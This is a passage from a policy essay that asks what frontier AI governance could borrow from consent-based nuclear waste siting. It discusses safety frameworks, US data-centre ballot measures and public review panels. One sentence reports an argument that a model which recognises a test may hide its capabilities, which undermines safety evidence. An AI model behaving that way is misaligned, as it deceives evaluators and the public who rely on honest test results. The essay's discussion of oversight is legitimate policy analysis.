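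The main weakness is that each company writes its own conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for evidence that developers had asked the public or regulators how much risk was acceptable. It found none at xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and gave the company 0% on this criterion. xAI's framework mentions that the public can use Grok on the social network X, but that doesn't show that the company asked people what risk they would accept.

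In Finland and Sweden, national rules set the radiation limit that the implementer must meet. *Bounding the Black Box* describes a similar practice in industrial safety, where engineers must set the required level before they design a system because that level determines what evidence they will need. A limit that the developer can change late in the process gives the public much less protection.

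A published condition can still leave people with very little choice. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) criticises consent-based siting for asking communities to say yes or no to a finished design. The Belgian partnerships partly avoided this, because residents of Dessel got a basement added to the design of their repository. A vote on a finished AI model would have the same fault, because people could only accept or reject it.

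*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests something closer to the Belgian approach. Anthropic steers its models with a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. The paper proposes that public bodies adopt such rules, publish the reasons for them, and renew or amend them through public procedures. Most people could not inspect a model's internals, but they could discuss when it should refuse a request or hand a decision back to a human. But good rules do not guarantee good behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests because of what it did, and better rules might not have changed that.

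### No host, no exit and no fair price

Most of the features that would not carry over depend on a place. Groundwater and lorries cross municipal boundaries, but people in Melgund have far more reason to care about Revell than people in Toronto do. The Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". Experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Those groups include nearly everyone, so the finding does not help in drawing a boundary.

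Giving every country a veto would not work either. If each of the 193 UN members independently had a 98% chance of agreeing to a proposal, the chance that all would agree would be about 2%. A smaller group could agree more easily, but it would be deciding for the countries left out.

Storuman and Malå could leave SKB's search and be as safe as before. But a person who refuses to use AI can still lose a job to it or have their bank records stolen with its help. A country that bans a model is somewhat better protected, because it can keep the model out of its hospitals and schools, but attackers abroad could still use it against that country. Refusing AI therefore means giving up many of its benefits while still facing much of the risk.

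Competition among volunteer communities has no useful counterpart in frontier AI for the same reason. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) argues that having several candidate sites shows each community that its choice is real, because the project can go elsewhere. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can also build elsewhere, but the town's residents remain exposed to whatever model it trains at the other site.

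Compensation works better for some AI harms than for others. A government could tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs, and could make developers pay for the damage from a cyberattack that their model made possible. Both policies would be sensible, but unlike Ignace's C$170 million, neither would buy anyone's agreement beforehand. Compensation makes no sense for the catastrophes that worry Häggström most, because they might leave no survivors to compensate.

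### Spent fuel exists and the next model does not

Arguments for a repository start from the fact that the waste already exists. If Östhammar had refused the repository, the fuel would have stayed in the pools at Oskarshamn, leaving the burden on somebody else. An AI model that nobody has trained yet is different, because the public can refuse it without leaving a dangerous object behind.

Under Swedish law, the government can sometimes override a municipality that refuses nuclear waste, but never one that refuses a reactor. A new frontier model is more like a new reactor than like spent fuel. By the same reasoning, the public should have a stronger right to refuse a model than a town has to refuse a repository.

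Developers could reply that somebody else will build the model anyway, so one country's refusal would not prevent the hazard. They could add that refusal also harms people if the model would have helped to cure diseases, and Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because AI might protect people from other disasters. The point about lost benefits is fair, and any public decision would have to weigh it. The point about rivals is weaker because it supports agreements that bind all developers and does little to excuse a company that is itself one of the rivals.

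The science is also far less settled for AI than for nuclear waste. Physicists know the half-life of plutonium-239, and the long argument over copper concerned only one of several barriers. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in nuclear power. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. The statistical rule for δ would also fail in that case, because 3,000 clean tests show little about a system that behaves differently outside tests.

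In the *Prioritization* survey, experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, even if developers and governments took practical steps to reduce them. But those estimates are opinions, whereas SKB calculated its figures from measured properties of rock, clay and metal. A lay panel could hear the AI experts and still have no verdict like SSM's to rely on. It could reasonably ask for larger safety margins or refuse until the evidence improves.

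### Towns that vote on data centres

AI has a physical location in the sense that companies train and run models in large data centres, and people who live nearby can vote on these. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that American voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres that year by 13 November, and that 46 of the results limited development. Most of these votes took place on 3 November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states that day.

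The ballots took several forms. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a guide to the measures, lists bans, caps on electricity use, zoning referendums, votes on agreements with developers and purely advisory questions. Three towns scheduled further votes for December:

| Town | What voters decide | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clarksville, Arkansas | Whether to uphold two ordinances that help finance a data centre | Up to US$55 billion in bonds |
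| Hollis, Maine | A 180-day moratorium on new or larger data centres | At least 2,500 square feet of data centre area |
| Mandan, North Dakota | A ban on large data centres | Total electricity demand of 25 megawatts or more |

As in siting, whoever writes the question has a good deal of influence. The moratorium in Hollis originally had a threshold of 25,000 square feet, but the town's select board cut it to 2,500 on 4 November, about a month before the vote. In Clarksville, residents will decide only how the town would help to finance the data centre, not directly whether it goes ahead.

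None of the December questions depends on what the computers would do. Mandan's limit applies equally to a centre that trains a frontier model and one that stores photographs. A company could run a dangerous model there on 24 megawatts, and a model trained in another state would still reach Mandan's residents through their phones. Reports on the November votes suggest that most people were not thinking about such risks. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites energy bills, land use and local control, while Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over utility costs and pollution.

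The AI Now Institute explains that local governments can grant a data centre a conditional permit and revoke it later if the developer breaks the terms. This gives a town more lasting control than Ignace has over its repository. But a condition that nobody trains dangerous models in the data centre would be very hard to enforce. The building's owner often rents out the computers, the tenants change, and a zoning officer has no way to examine what the tenants run. The company could also train the model somewhere else.

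The results are weak evidence of what Americans in general think about data centres, since organised opponents put most of the measures on the ballot. In Clarksville, residents collected 425 signatures for each of the two referendums. Even so, the results contrast strikingly with the vote in Ignace, where 77% supported going on with a nuclear waste repository. Ignace had 14 years, its own consultants and a contract, while many towns learn of a data centre after the developer has chosen the land. That probably explains part of the contrast, as does the fact that a data centre can raise everyone's electricity bill.

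Maine's legislators passed the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centres in spring 2026, but the governor vetoed it, according to *Community Permission The New Critical Path for US Data Center Delivery*, which also counts similar proposals in more than ten other states. Fortune (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took AI data centres off the state's fast track and required local approval and enforceable commitments on power, water and community benefits. He also barred state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements, which can hide a project's terms from the people who have to approve it. A Brookings report recommends legally binding agreements between developers and host communities on jobs, tax revenue and training.

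Pennsylvania's rules are close to consent-based siting, and other states could copy them without much difficulty. This would make data centres fairer to the people who live near them. One risk is that a company that wins a town's approval for its buildings will speak as if it had also won approval for its technology.

### Whether a partial borrowing is worth having

A sceptic could fairly say that without a host community, a safe exit or a settled verdict on safety, what remains of consent-based siting is not worth adopting. The best reply is that people outside AI companies now have no comparable right to refuse a model's release. In September, a few people at OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody else could have refused if they had chosen to release it. They seem to have decided well, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

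Weak forms of public involvement have also helped siting somewhat. The Swedish critics of the copper canister did not stop the repository, but they improved the evidence for it. Critics with their own funding and a right to see test results could improve the evidence about AI in the same way, even if they never won a vote.

The most serious objection is that a partial process could produce an approval that nobody was entitled to give. Östhammar's residents had elected the council that answered for them, but a jury of 350 people or the parliament of one country would be answering for billions of people who had no part in choosing it. Developers would cite the approval, as the NWMO will be able to cite the letters of support that Ignace has promised to write. False consent could be worse than none for people the technology later harmed, because they would be told that the public had agreed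 to it, which would weaken their complaint against the company.

This is a good reason not to let such a body give approval. A public panel on AI could follow the same rule as a repository's host, which may ask for more protection than the law requires but not less. The panel could refuse a new level of capability or add conditions, while the developer and the regulator stayed fully responsible for anything it did not refuse. Nobody could then cite its decision not to object as consent.

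A refusal would also affect people who never chose the panel, including patients who might have benefited from the model. But a later panel could reverse a refusal once the evidence improved, whereas some of the harms Häggström describes would be permanent. A national panel would protect people abroad only to the extent that its government had power over developers. Those people would still need their own governments to agree on common limits, which the signatories of the Paris Call have not done.
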